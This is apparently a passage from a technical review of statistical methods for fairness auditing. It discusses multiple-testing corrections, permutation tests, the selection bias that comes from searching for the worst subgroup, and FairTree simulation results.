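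In the COMPAS data, for example, age and ethnicity are strongly related, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Models in the study were trained with a penalty on the distance covariance between their predictions and the combined attributes. At the strongest setting, this covariance fell from 0.0133 to 0.0004, but the measure of mutual dependence fell only from 0.0236 to 0.0060. According to the study, a significant result in a test of mutual independence could come from the relationship between the attributes or from their relationship with the output, and its methods cannot reliably separate the two. Shuffling the attributes together avoids this problem because it tests only their relationship with the output.

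The study's preferred fairness measure is a Jensen-Shannon divergence which, as defined there, equals the MI between the predictions and the subgroups. The divergence fell from 0.194 to 0.021. Some of the remaining 0.021 is probably chance, because with 24 subgroups and about 1,500 validation records, the plug-in estimate would average about 0.008 nats under independence even if the predictions took only two values.

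### Correcting for many subgroups

When an auditor tests m subgroups, family-wise control limits the probability of any false alarm. The Bonferroni method tests each subgroup at level/m. Holm's method, which FairTest uses to correct its p-values, compares the smallest p-value with level/m, the next with level/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It is valid under the same conditions as Bonferroni and always rejects at least as many hypotheses.

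False discovery rate control instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups. The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × level/m, and flags the first k subgroups. Suppose an auditor tests ten subgroups at the 5% level, and the five smallest p-values are as follows:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
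|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni flags one subgroup and Holm flags two. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four if the other five p-values are large. The third subgroup's p-value is above its own limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg still flags that subgroup because the fourth subgroup's p-value is within its limit.

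If no subgroup has a real disparity, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of at least one flag, as Tang and colleagues point out. The two kinds of control differ once some disparities are real. With 100 flagged subgroups, a 5% false discovery rate allows about five of them to be false on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or positively related in a particular sense. For m tests, a version that allows any kind of dependence divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 6 for FairTest's 224 subpopulations.

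*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that false discovery control is enough for flagging, because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of good performance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses it to flag individual subgroups in large samples. False discovery control is reasonable when someone will investigate each flag. A regulator who intends to penalise a company over one named subgroup needs family-wise control, because a low average share of false flags is only weak evidence that the flag on that subgroup is correct.

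These corrections also work with betting. Podkopaev and colleagues tested six pairs of cities for related temperatures and required each test to reach a wealth of 6 divided by the significance level. For 26 subgroups at the 5% level, the required wealth is 520 instead of 20, which takes roughly twice as many records to reach.

### Searching for the worst subgroup

An auditor who searches for the subgroup with the largest gap and tests only that one has in effect tested every subgroup searched, even if the report shows a single test. With 50 independent yes-or-no characteristics and a fair system, the smallest p-value is below 5% in 92% of audits.

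Testing the selected subgroups on fresh data solves this, because a subgroup that stood out only by chance is no more likely than any other to stand out again. FairTest therefore holds back half of its data for the tests. An auditor who cannot spare that many records can apply a Bonferroni correction that counts every subgroup the search could have chosen, or repeat the whole search on each shuffled copy of the data and compare the largest gap in the real data with the largest gap in each copy. The shuffles should move each person's attributes together. Repeating the search accounts for overlap between subgroups, so it is usually less strict than Bonferroni.

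*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a tree-based search for subgroups in which a model makes different errors. At each step, the search tests every attribute with a Bonferroni correction, splits the data on the attribute with the smallest p-value, and repeats this in both parts. It does not test whether outputs are independent of the attributes, but it has the same multiple testing problem.

One version compares the groups' average loss with 5,000 shuffles. The other, a fluctuation test, sorts the records by the attribute, subtracts the overall mean from each prediction error, and keeps a running total. It divides this total by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and rejects at the 5% level if the result is ever more than 1.358 from zero. For a continuous attribute such as age, this tests all possible cut-offs at once.

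Debelak simulated five yes-or-no attributes, none of them related to the errors, and included SliceLine, an existing search tool, with a threshold tuned for sensitivity:

| Records | FairTree, permutation | FairTree, fluctuation | SliceLine, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 94.3% |
| 200 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 4.0% | 3.1% | 25.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 4.6% | 3.2% |

Both versions of FairTree kept the family-wise rate close to 5% or below. SliceLine ranks subgroups by their loss and has no stated significance level, so the false alarm rate at a given threshold varies with sample size. At its default threshold, it raised no false alarms and detected no real differences.

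With 500 records and a shift of 0.2 in one group's errors, the fluctuation test detected a difference in 93.5% of datasets, against 9.0% for the permutation version. The permutation version did worse because it compares squared errors, which such a shift barely changes, whereas the fluctuation test uses signed errors. The shuffling itself is not the problem, so a permutation test that used signed errors would probably recover most of the power.

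The false alarm rates in the table cover only yes-or-no attributes, so they don't show what happens when the permutation version searches over cut-offs or groupings of categories. They also apply only to a model with no differences. If there is a difference and FairTree correctly splits on it, it then tests both parts at 5%, so the probability of a false further split can approach 10%.

The fluctuation test is also sensitive to the row order of tied records. If the file is in date order and the errors drifted over time, the test could reject even if the groups don't differ, so the auditor should put tied records in random order.

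FairTree can also identify the wrong attribute. In one simulation, an essay-scoring model penalised essays on a topic that girls and boys chose at different rates. The fluctuation test always found a difference, but it identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of datasets. Testing for gender differences within each topic would help to separate the effects of topic and gender.
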